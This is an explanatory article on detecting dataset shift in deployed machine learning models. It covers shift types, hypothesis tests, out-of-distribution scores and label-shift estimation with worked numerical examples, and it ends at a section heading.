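# Detecting dataset shift in deployed machine learning

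## What dataset shift is and what a detector must decide

Dataset shift, also called distribution shift or drift, is a difference between the data a machine learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model that sorts images, predicts illness or flags fraud learns from past examples, each consisting of an input and its correct answer, called the label. Developers measure the model's accuracy on examples kept out of training, and that figure holds in deployment only while new inputs and their labels follow the same probability distribution as the old ones. To detect shift, researchers compare reference data with deployment data. Reference data are a sample from the training distribution that was not used in training, while deployment data are the inputs that arrive in use, normally without labels.

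Training data and deployment data can differ from the first day. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took blood from university students instead. A classifier could then separate the sick from the healthy almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would help with real patients. In other cases, conditions change after deployment. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of electricity demand models that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

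Ordinary software often fails visibly. For example, a function stops with an error if it receives text where it needs a number. Machine learning systems "tend to fail silently", as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton wrote in *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study that compares shift detectors on image data. A classifier applies the same arithmetic to any array of the right size, so it produces well-formed softmax scores (one per class, summing to one) for random noise as well as for a familiar photograph.

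Labels would expose the errors, but they tend to come late. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their decision thresholds. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not. AUROC fell from 0.86 at validation to 0.79 after the first six months of use for a model that predicts risk from scans, and from 0.84 to 0.82 for the least affected system. Labels for acute deterioration took one to three days to arrive, and confirmed diagnoses two to eight weeks.

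Sometimes people are the first to notice a problem. In April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused a sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names dataset shift as a possible cause, but many patients were gravely ill that spring, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. It is uncertain how commonly deployed models degrade. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a finding by Vela and colleagues that 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset degraded over time, and warns against reading that figure as the share of deployed tools that will degrade.

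### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Let p be the reference distribution and q the deployment distribution over inputs x and labels y. The distribution p(x) describes how often different inputs occur, p(y|x) describes how likely each label is for a given input, p(y) describes how common each class is, and p(x|y) describes what inputs in a given class look like. Dataset shift means q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y), and the usual taxonomy classifies shifts by which of these distributions changes.

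- **Covariate shift:** q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). A classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs receives cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, but the model has had no practice with drawings.
- **Label shift:** q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). In flu season more patients have flu, and each case looks as it did before.
- **Concept shift:** q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The same fizzy drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another, so a model that learned the word in one region gives the wrong answer in the other.

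According to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, covariate shift is the natural assumption when x causes y, and label shift when y causes x, as a disease causes its symptoms.

The categories overlap. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 10% of other patients, and that flu rises from 5% to 30% of patients. The share of patients with fever, and so p(x), changes from 13.5% to 31%. The probability that a feverish patient has flu also rises, from 30% to 77%, so p(y|x) changes too, even though flu causes fever as often as before. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that a change in class proportions generally alters both, and show that some changes meet the definitions of covariate and label shift at once. It therefore helps to use the term *pure* concept shift when p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not.

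Real shifts rarely involve only one of these types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) notes criticism that covariate shift and label shift are each too narrow on their own, and analyses a family of shifts that combines them. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a drift-detection tool, keeps the taxonomy because knowing which factor changed lets an operator tell what remedy is possible. The terminology can be confusing, because many authors call a change in p(x) "virtual drift", a change in p(y|x) "real drift", and label shift "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

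### The decision as a hypothesis test

A detector has only samples, and even two samples from the same distribution differ a little. It must decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, which is a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the inputs have not changed, p(x) = q(x), and the alternative is p(x) ≠ q(x). The detector computes a statistic, a number that grows with the difference between the samples, and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. It raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a significance level α, which the operator fixes in advance, often at 0.05.

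Suppose 20% of a road camera's reference images are dim, meaning their average brightness is below a fixed value, and the reference set is large enough to treat this share as exact. The detector counts the dim images in a window, the batch of recent inputs being checked, and tests for an increase. If nothing has shifted, a window of 100 images contains 27 or more dim ones 5.6% of the time. A count of 27 therefore gives a p-value of 0.056 and no alarm at α = 0.05, while a count of 28 gives 0.034 and raises an alarm.

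Such a test can err by raising an alarm when nothing has shifted (a false alarm, or type I error) or by raising none when something has (a missed shift, or type II error). The significance level caps the probability of a false alarm. Power is the probability of an alarm when a shift has happened, so the probability of missing the shift is one minus the power. If the true share of dim images rises to 25%, a window of 100 images contains the 28 dim ones needed for an alarm only about 28% of the time. A window of 1,000, where the alarm starts at 222 dim images, detects the same shift about 98% of the time.

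A detector that raises no alarm may therefore have missed a shift. The 100-image detector raises no alarm in 97% of windows when nothing has changed, and in 72% when the share of dim images has risen by a quarter. One window without an alarm therefore favours stability over that shift by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. As Halsey stresses in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025), a p-value can count against the null hypothesis but never for it. An operator who wants positive evidence of stability needs another procedure, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference larger than a stated margin.

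No test can detect every shift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) explains that for any fixed amount of data, some shifts are too small to detect. Designers therefore control the false alarm rate and accept missing some mild shifts, which usually matter less. Very large windows cause the opposite problem, because a test on enough data flags differences too small to matter. For this reason, one of DataEval's detectors caps the sample size in its formula at 75, so the average it monitors must move by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. Even then, an alarm shows that the inputs differ, but not whether the model now performs worse.

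### One input or a whole window

A monitor can also test whether a single input x is unlike the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test on a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that x comes from the training distribution, and the detector rejects it when a score for x crosses a threshold. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) puts this test and the window test into one framework. For a single input, the p-value is the share of reference inputs whose confidence score is as low or lower. For a window, the framework compares the distribution of scores with the distribution in the reference data.

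The two tests can disagree and both be right. If dim images rise from 20% to 60% of the camera's output, each one still resembles many in the reference set, so only their share of the output reveals the change. Conversely, one picture taken through a cracked lens barely moves the average of 1,000, but the model's prediction for it may be badly wrong. An operator can withhold the prediction for one odd input or pass the input to a person, whereas a shifted window calls for an investigation and perhaps a new model.

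### From raw data to an alarm

Most detectors use the same four steps, which are set out below following the pipeline of Rabanser and colleagues. The survey by Hinder and colleagues describes a similar pipeline that starts with the choice of window.

1. **Choose a representation.** An image contains thousands of numbers, and tests lose power in so many dimensions. The detector therefore reduces each input to something smaller, such as its brightness, a network's internal features or a softmax output. The reduction can discard the shift itself, because many inputs map to the same value. A brightness detector would miss a camera fault that swapped red and blue.
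2. **Compute a statistic.** This is the number that measures how far the deployment data lie from the reference data in that representation.
3. **Set a threshold.** For some statistics theory supplies the distribution under the null hypothesis. For others the detector pools both samples, splits the pool at random many times, recomputes the statistic for each split and takes the value that only a fraction α of the splits exceed. The reference data must be held out from training, since a network fits its training examples more closely than new ones and the comparison would show a difference with no shift at all.
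4. **Raise an alarm** when the statistic passes the threshold.

Five families of methods carry out these steps differently. One relies on an auxiliary task, which is a second task whose answers need no human labels, such as predicting the angle by which a program has rotated an image.

| Family | What goes in | What the method compares | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly and out-of-distribution scoring | One input, or the network's features or outputs for it | Its score with a threshold from reference data | One |
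| Predicted class frequencies | The model's predicted class for each input | Class counts in the window with reference counts | A window |
| Auxiliary task | Inputs with a question whose answer is known | Performance on the task with reference performance | A window |
| Two-sample test | Inputs, features or softmax outputs | The distributions of the two samples | A window |
| Domain classifier | Both samples, marked "reference" or "deployment" | The classifier's accuracy on held-out data with chance | A window large enough to split for training and testing |

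### The limit of detection without labels

All five families share one blind spot, and a short proof establishes it. Let X be the reference inputs and X′ the inputs in the deployment window. A label-free detector is a rule φ that turns (X, X′) into 1 for an alarm or 0 for none. It may also use the deployed model, the reference labels and random numbers, because none of these depends on the deployment labels. Now suppose the shift is pure concept shift: p(y|x) changes, and the window of inputs keeps its distribution. Then (X, X′) has exactly the distribution it would have had without any shift, and so

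P(φ = 1 under concept shift) = P(φ = 1 under no shift) ≤ α

When the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not, a test that uses only the inputs has power no greater than its false alarm rate. A better representation does not help, since every representation is a function of the inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight but the stream of pictures stays the same.

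For the cases in between, Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, bounds the performance of detectors that pool a score from each input. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of a window before and after the shift, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. An alarm is an event, so power can exceed the false alarm rate by at most δ. Equivalently, balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on shifted and unshifted data, can be at most (1 + δ)/2. The bound also explains why windows help. For the road camera, knowing only whether one image is dim gives δ = 0.05, so a detector's power can exceed its false alarm rate by at most five percentage points. The difference was 24 points with the 100-image window and more than 90 with the 1,000-image window.

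Experiments agree with the theory. Sanderink pooled scores over 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Detection reached an AUROC of 0.955 (0.5 is chance) when the pictures were visibly corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when Sanderink changed the labels without changing the distribution of inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise reports that, for risk models in two domains, no label-free measure changed at all in any window under pure concept shift.

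Fraudsters create this situation deliberately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who change their fraud while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. Many other concept shifts also change the inputs, and a detector may then fire in response to the input change rather than the concept shift itself.

Even a clear change in p(x) doesn't show whether p(y|x) has changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that unlabelled deployment data determine a model's accuracy only if a further assumption about the shift determines p(y|x). In the flu example, suppose a clinic's model predicts flu for every patient with a fever and for nobody else, and the share of feverish patients rises from 13.5% to 31%. The model is now right for 87% of patients under label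 shift, but for 77% under covariate shift, where a feverish patient is no more likely to have flu than before. The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, but flu tests on a few dozen of the feverish patients would show which shift had occurred.

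## Scoring single inputs: anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how different a single input is from the training data. A detector flags an input x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Many papers use the opposite sign, so that a high score means a normal input. Many scores reuse numbers that the deployed classifier already produces, so they need little extra computation. Others need a separate model of the inputs or an auxiliary task such as predicting rotation.

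### Softmax scores and the threshold

Suppose the road camera feeds a classifier that sorts vehicles into cars, lorries and bicycles. For each image, the network's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_k into softmax scores:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, to find unfamiliar inputs. Written as an OOD score, it is

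s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

The score assumes that a network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

For an image of an ordinary car, a classifier might output the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The largest softmax value is 403.4/413.5 = 0.976, so the OOD score is 1 − 0.976 = 0.024. For a three-wheeled taxi, a vehicle absent from the training data, the classifier might output the logits 2, 1 and 0. The largest softmax value is then 0.665 and the score is 0.335. The operator scores 1,000 held-out reference images and sets the threshold at the value that 950 of the scores do not exceed. If that value is 0.20, the detector accepts the car and flags the taxi.

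Papers usually report a score's *false positive rate at 95% true positives*, or FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. The name can mislead because "positive" here means normal, so a false positive is a missed OOD input. The false alarm rate is fixed at 5%.

A detector with a good FPR95 can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and the detector's FPR95 is 33%. It flags 67 of the OOD images and about 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only about 12% of its flags are correct.

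Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the ranking of inputs by confidence was much more useful than the confidence values. A network trained on handwritten digits assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 0.95 against photographs of scenes. Confidence worked less well when the new data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, it separated newswire from weblog text with an AUROC of only 0.61.

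### Energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. Suppose a fallen tree produces the logits 2, −2 and −3. Each is four lower than the car's, so the softmax values are identical and the detector accepts the tree. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the missing information, called the energy:

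E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The general formula also includes a scaling constant called the temperature, which is set to one here. Energy is low when at least one logit is large.

| Image | Logits | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6, 2, 1 | 0.024 | −6.02 |
| Fallen tree | 2, −2, −3 | 0.024 | −2.02 |
| Three-wheeled taxi | 2, 1, 0 | 0.335 | −2.41 |

If 95% of reference images have an energy of −3.5 or less, the detector now flags both the tree and the taxi. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with real images. A CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number had maximum softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

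Across six OOD datasets, energy lowered the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the datasets. Liu and colleagues argue that energy also has a better theoretical basis, because inputs with high energy can be interpreted as having low probability density. But ordinary training does not guarantee this, because adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy without changing the softmax values or the training loss.

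### Distance in feature space

A score can also use the network's features, the numbers in the layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features f(x) lie from those of the nearest class:

1. Compute the mean feature vector μ_c of the training examples in each class c.
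2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how features vary around their class mean.
3. Take the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class:

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1. A deviation of 3 then adds 1 to the score along the first feature and 9 along the second. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance.

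With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the OOD data, the FPR95 was 67.5% for the softmax score and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues reduced the latter to 3.6% by changing each image slightly to lower its Mahalanobis distance and by combining scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Much of the gain over the softmax score therefore came from these two additions. An earlier method called ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), similarly changes the image, but to raise its softmax confidence.

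*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that the Mahalanobis score works about as well when a single Gaussian replaces the separate Gaussians for each class. The single-Gaussian score uses neither the network's predicted class nor its confidence, so the distance measures something other than confidence.

### Isolation forests and one-class support vector machines

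Two older methods need no classifier, and operators can apply them to tables of measurements or to a network's features. An isolation forest consists of many random trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random point, and repeats this until the cuts have separated the training points from one another. An unusual point tends to end up alone after few cuts. If h(x) is the average number of cuts for x, and c(n) is the average expected for a random tree built on n points, the score is

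s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

With trees built on 256 points, c(n) is about 10.2. An input that takes an average of 10.2 cuts to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes only five scores 0.71. The method assumes that anomalies are rare and stand out in individual features, since each cut uses only one feature.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data. It maps each input x to a high-dimensional vector φ(x) and finds a direction w and an offset ρ such that w·φ(x) ≥ ρ for most training points. The score s(x) = ρ − w·φ(x) is positive when the input lies outside the boundary. The parameter ν caps the share of training points that may fall outside. The method assumes that φ places similar inputs close together, which is hard to achieve for raw images.

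### Reconstruction error and density

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input x and then rebuilds it as g(x). The reconstruction score is the squared error, s(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖². Using this score to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that a network trained on normal inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. One advantage is that the error can be traced to specific parts of the input. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used generative models to find the regions of scans that had caused a liver segmentation model to fail. On abdominal scans, another distance worked better than squared error for comparing the scans with their reconstructions.

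A more direct approach is to model the distribution of inputs itself. A deep generative model learns a density p_θ(x) from the training data, and the score is s(x) = −log p_θ(x). Inputs to which the model assigns low density therefore get high scores, but this method fails badly on some simple cases.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p_θ(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. At 3,072 pixel values per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers, so a detector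 that flags low likelihood would do worse than chance.

The same reversal appeared in two other families of generative model, and when a model trained on pictures of clothing scored handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, so the reversal did not occur in the opposite direction.

### Typicality and model error

One explanation is that the likeliest inputs may not be typical. If a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet it occurs only about three times in ten trillion attempts. Almost every sequence actually tossed has around 75 heads, because so many sequences do. In the same way, a model could assign an image a higher density than any training image and still almost never generate an image like it.

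Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M inputs, their statistic is

| (1/M) Σ_m −log p_θ(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p_θ(x) over the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out data. For the CIFAR-10 model, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten. It thus gained most of its power from looking at several inputs together. Even with batches of 150, it flagged only about 20% of those from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 classes. For a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces, and the test could not separate them.

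Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to errors in the model instead. The typicality explanation requires images of house numbers to be possible, though very rare, draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution, which they consider implausible. If that distribution cannot produce such images, their true density is zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them.

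They also show that a tiny error is enough to cause the reversal. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 impossible ones. A model spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the impossible images. Each impossible image then has a probability of one in a million, while each normal image has 0.99 in a million. The model generates normal images 99% of the time but ranks every impossible image above every normal one.

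Another objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, replacing any one sequence of 75 heads in the set with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests work because they compensate for a known error in the models. They admit that nobody can test their assumption that the two kinds of image never overlap. Despite the criticism, *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes that a typicality score based on the gradient of the likelihood does well on several benchmarks. On either explanation, a high likelihood from such a model is poor evidence that an input is normal.

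When normal and OOD inputs overlap, even the exact density of normal inputs may not be the best score. Suppose normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the true density of normal inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score and has an AUROC of 0.86. Using x itself as the score raises the AUROC to 0.92, because it uses information about which side the OOD inputs come from, which a density model of normal data does not contain. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that for any score, there are OOD distributions that it detects no better than chance.

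### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores taken from classifiers have a flaw that refinement cannot remove. A classifier learns what separates its training classes from one another, but training does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else. A network that tells cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Softmax and energy scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and the Mahalanobis score measures distance in features learned to separate the known classes. None of these scores is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

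Their experiments show both kinds of failure. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful feature directions. But these directions differed between OOD datasets, so an operator could not choose them in advance.

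The networks made low-confidence predictions on normal photographs that show several objects, and the scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also made confident predictions on many OOD images. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, the average FPR95 was over 60% for softmax, energy and two similar scores.

Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

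- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
- **Adding a class for "anything else".** A network that had seen cups as examples of this class later recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights.** This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, although new kinds of object remain just as possible.
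- **Using larger networks and more data.** This helped, but even a very large network trained on internet-scale data left an error of over 5% that they attribute to indistinguishable features.

The scores have empirical support. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites Hendrycks and Gimpel's results as evidence that classifier outputs can reveal OOD inputs without a model of p(x), and calls the softmax score a baseline that is not easy to beat. Li and colleagues themselves call the simple scores highly competitive and agree that pretraining on many classes usually helps.

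Operators often care more about whether a prediction is wrong than about where the input came from, and uncertainty about the label is directly relevant to that. For CIFAR-10, the softmax score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.93. By this standard, one of the failures that Li and colleagues report seems less serious. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another stayed confident on a second dataset, but that dataset has the same task and the same three labels, so some of the confidence may have been justified.

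They propose estimating the probability that an input is OOD, but by Bayes' rule this probability depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x), and so on what OOD inputs look like. The proof by Zhang and colleagues means that every detector must make some assumption about that. The 5% figure is also not conclusive, because it comes from a linear classifier, and a curved boundary might separate more of the same features. None of this solves the problem of the confidently misread aeroplane, which remains the strongest reason not to rely on a classifier's confidence alone.

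### Current benchmarks

The softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores now serve mainly as baselines. Most comparisons use OpenOOD, a benchmark with standard datasets and metrics. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes its two levels of difficulty. Near-OOD inputs belong to unseen classes that are similar to the training classes, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers or textures, differ greatly in content or style. The current version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), includes results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet.

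Researchers continue to propose new scores. *RankOOD* (2025) uses the order in which a network ranks the classes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 earlier ones, separately for near and far inputs and for several types of network. A single overall ranking would be misleading because a method's lead can depend on the data. Li and colleagues found that ViM, which combines features and logits and had top results on some benchmarks, did not consistently beat the plain softmax or Mahalanobis scores.

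Researchers have also begun to test beyond everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a benchmark of medical images and one of industrial images. Developers had tuned most existing methods on everyday photographs, so the study retuned their settings for each benchmark, using OOD validation examples where the benchmark supplied them. An operator who does not know what shift is coming has no such examples and may get worse results than the published ones.

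### Shifts that no single input reveals

A window can shift while every input in it looks normal, as with the rise in dim images. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect density model misses the shift. Points with two features first form a round Gaussian cloud, then move onto a diagonal line through the centre, each keeping its distance from the centre. The model's density depends only on that distance, so the scores have exactly the same distribution as before. Averaging the scores of a million points would not reveal the shift, although a plot of a few dozen points would show a line instead of a cloud.

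Counting the flagged inputs in a window turns a single-input score into a test of the whole window. If the threshold is set so that 95% of normal images pass, a window of 200 normal images contains ten flagged ones on average, and 16 or more only 4.4% of the time, so the operator can raise an alarm at 16. But this works only for shifts that make more inputs look unusual. If lorries rise from 20% to 60% of traffic, and are as easy to classify as cars, the share of flagged images stays at about 5%.

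### Rare inputs without a shift

The converse also happens: an input can be unfamiliar although nothing has shifted. A snow-covered ambulance may have been possible all along but missing from the training sample. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of how common such inputs are. They divide the possible inputs into states, such as combinations of vehicle, weather and time of day. Let P(u) be the probability of state u in deployment and N(u) the number of times it occurs in a sample of n examples. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of the states that occur fewer than τ times:

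B(τ) = Σ_u P(u) · 1[N(u) < τ]

where 1[·] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. For τ = 1, this is the probability that the next input belongs to a state the sample lacks altogether. A classical result, the Good–Turing estimate, puts it at roughly the number of states seen exactly once, divided by n. If 40 states occur once each among 1,000 road images, about 4% of future images should come from states not yet seen, even if traffic never changes.

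The model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on well-covered and poorly covered states, weighted by how often each occurs. If 20% of inputs fall in poorly covered states, and the model is right for 60% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 88%. Collecting more examples of the poorly covered states may raise that figure, but detecting shift will not.

Pal and colleagues estimate a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5, both for data from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. The estimate depends on how finely one divides the states, and they divided the motion data more finely for this comparison than elsewhere in the study. They also estimated P(u) as the state's share of the sample, which gives unseen states a probability of zero, rather than by the Good–Turing method. The hospital result therefore means that about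 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred at most four times, which is unsurprising in such a small sample with so many possible codes. A model may also handle a rare state well if the state resembles common ones.

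## Watching how often each class is predicted

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. A clinic trains it in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months it flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. The classifier is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. An outbreak would explain the rise even if each individual X-ray looked like those in the training data.

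The share of patients flagged usually differs from the share who are sick. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls counting the predictions "classify and count" and notes that it gives biased results under some kinds of shift. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients. It flags 0.1% of patients when 0.1% are sick, but only about 5% when 6.2% are sick.

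### From predicted classes to true classes

Write ŷ for the class that the classifier predicts. The classifier computes ŷ from the input x alone, and under label shift the inputs within each class look as they did before. Each kind of mistake therefore stays as common as it was: q(ŷ = i | y = j) = p(ŷ = i | y = j). Summing over the true classes gives

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The probabilities C_ij = p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the confusion matrix C. Each column describes how the classifier distributes the inputs of one true class among its predictions. If q_ŷ and q_y are the lists of predicted and true class proportions in deployment, the equation becomes q_ŷ = C q_y. The same holds for the reference data, and subtracting one from the other gives

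q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (q_y − p_y)

If C is invertible, the left side is zero only when q_y = p_y. The predicted proportions therefore change exactly when the true proportions do, so an operator can test for label shift without deployment labels. This test is called black box shift detection (BBSD) because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Inverting C also gives an estimate of the new proportions, q_y = C⁻¹ q_ŷ, which Lipton and colleagues call black box shift estimation.

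The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. **Label shift.** The class proportions may change, but p(x|y) does not.
2. **No new classes.** Every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in the training data. Otherwise C has no column for it.
3. **An invertible confusion matrix.** Two different sets of true proportions never produce the same predicted proportions.

The classifier does not need to be accurate or well calibrated. Before deployment, an operator can estimate C from labelled reference data and check that it is invertible. The other two assumptions cannot be checked this way because they concern deployment data, which has no labels.

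### A worked example

Suppose another clinic's classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80, meaning it flags 80% of sick patients, and a false positive rate of 0.05. The reference data contain 1,000 patients, of whom 10% are sick. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones, or 12.5% of the total. If π is the prevalence (the share of patients who are sick), the flagged share r is

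r = 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.75π

and so π = (r − 0.05)/0.75. If the classifier flags 20% of patients in deployment, the estimated prevalence is 0.15/0.75 = 20%. The true and flagged shares happen to coincide at this value.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers.

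Before acting on the estimate, the clinic should check that chance doesn't explain the rise. Pearson's chi-squared test compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if both samples had the same proportions:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

Suppose the 20% consists of 80 flagged patients out of 400. Together the two samples contain 205 flagged patients out of 1,400, or 14.6%, which gives these expected counts:

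| Sample | Flagged: observed | Flagged: expected | Not flagged: observed | Not flagged: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 125 | 146.4 | 875 | 853.6 |
| Deployment | 80 | 58.6 | 320 | 341.4 |

The sum is X² = 3.1 + 7.8 + 0.5 + 1.3, or about 12.9 using the unrounded terms. With K classes and no shift, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Here K = 2 and the p-value is about 0.0003, so the detector raises an alarm. If the clinic had seen 8 flagged patients out of 40 instead, X² would be about 1.9 and the p-value about 0.16. The estimated prevalence would still be 20%, but the evidence for a shift would be weak.

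The test assumes the inputs are independent. If the 400 X-rays were ten near-identical images from each of 40 patients, the evidence would be closer in strength to 8 out of 40 than to 80 out of 400, and the alarm could be false. Consecutive frames from a road camera cause the same problem.

### The original experiment

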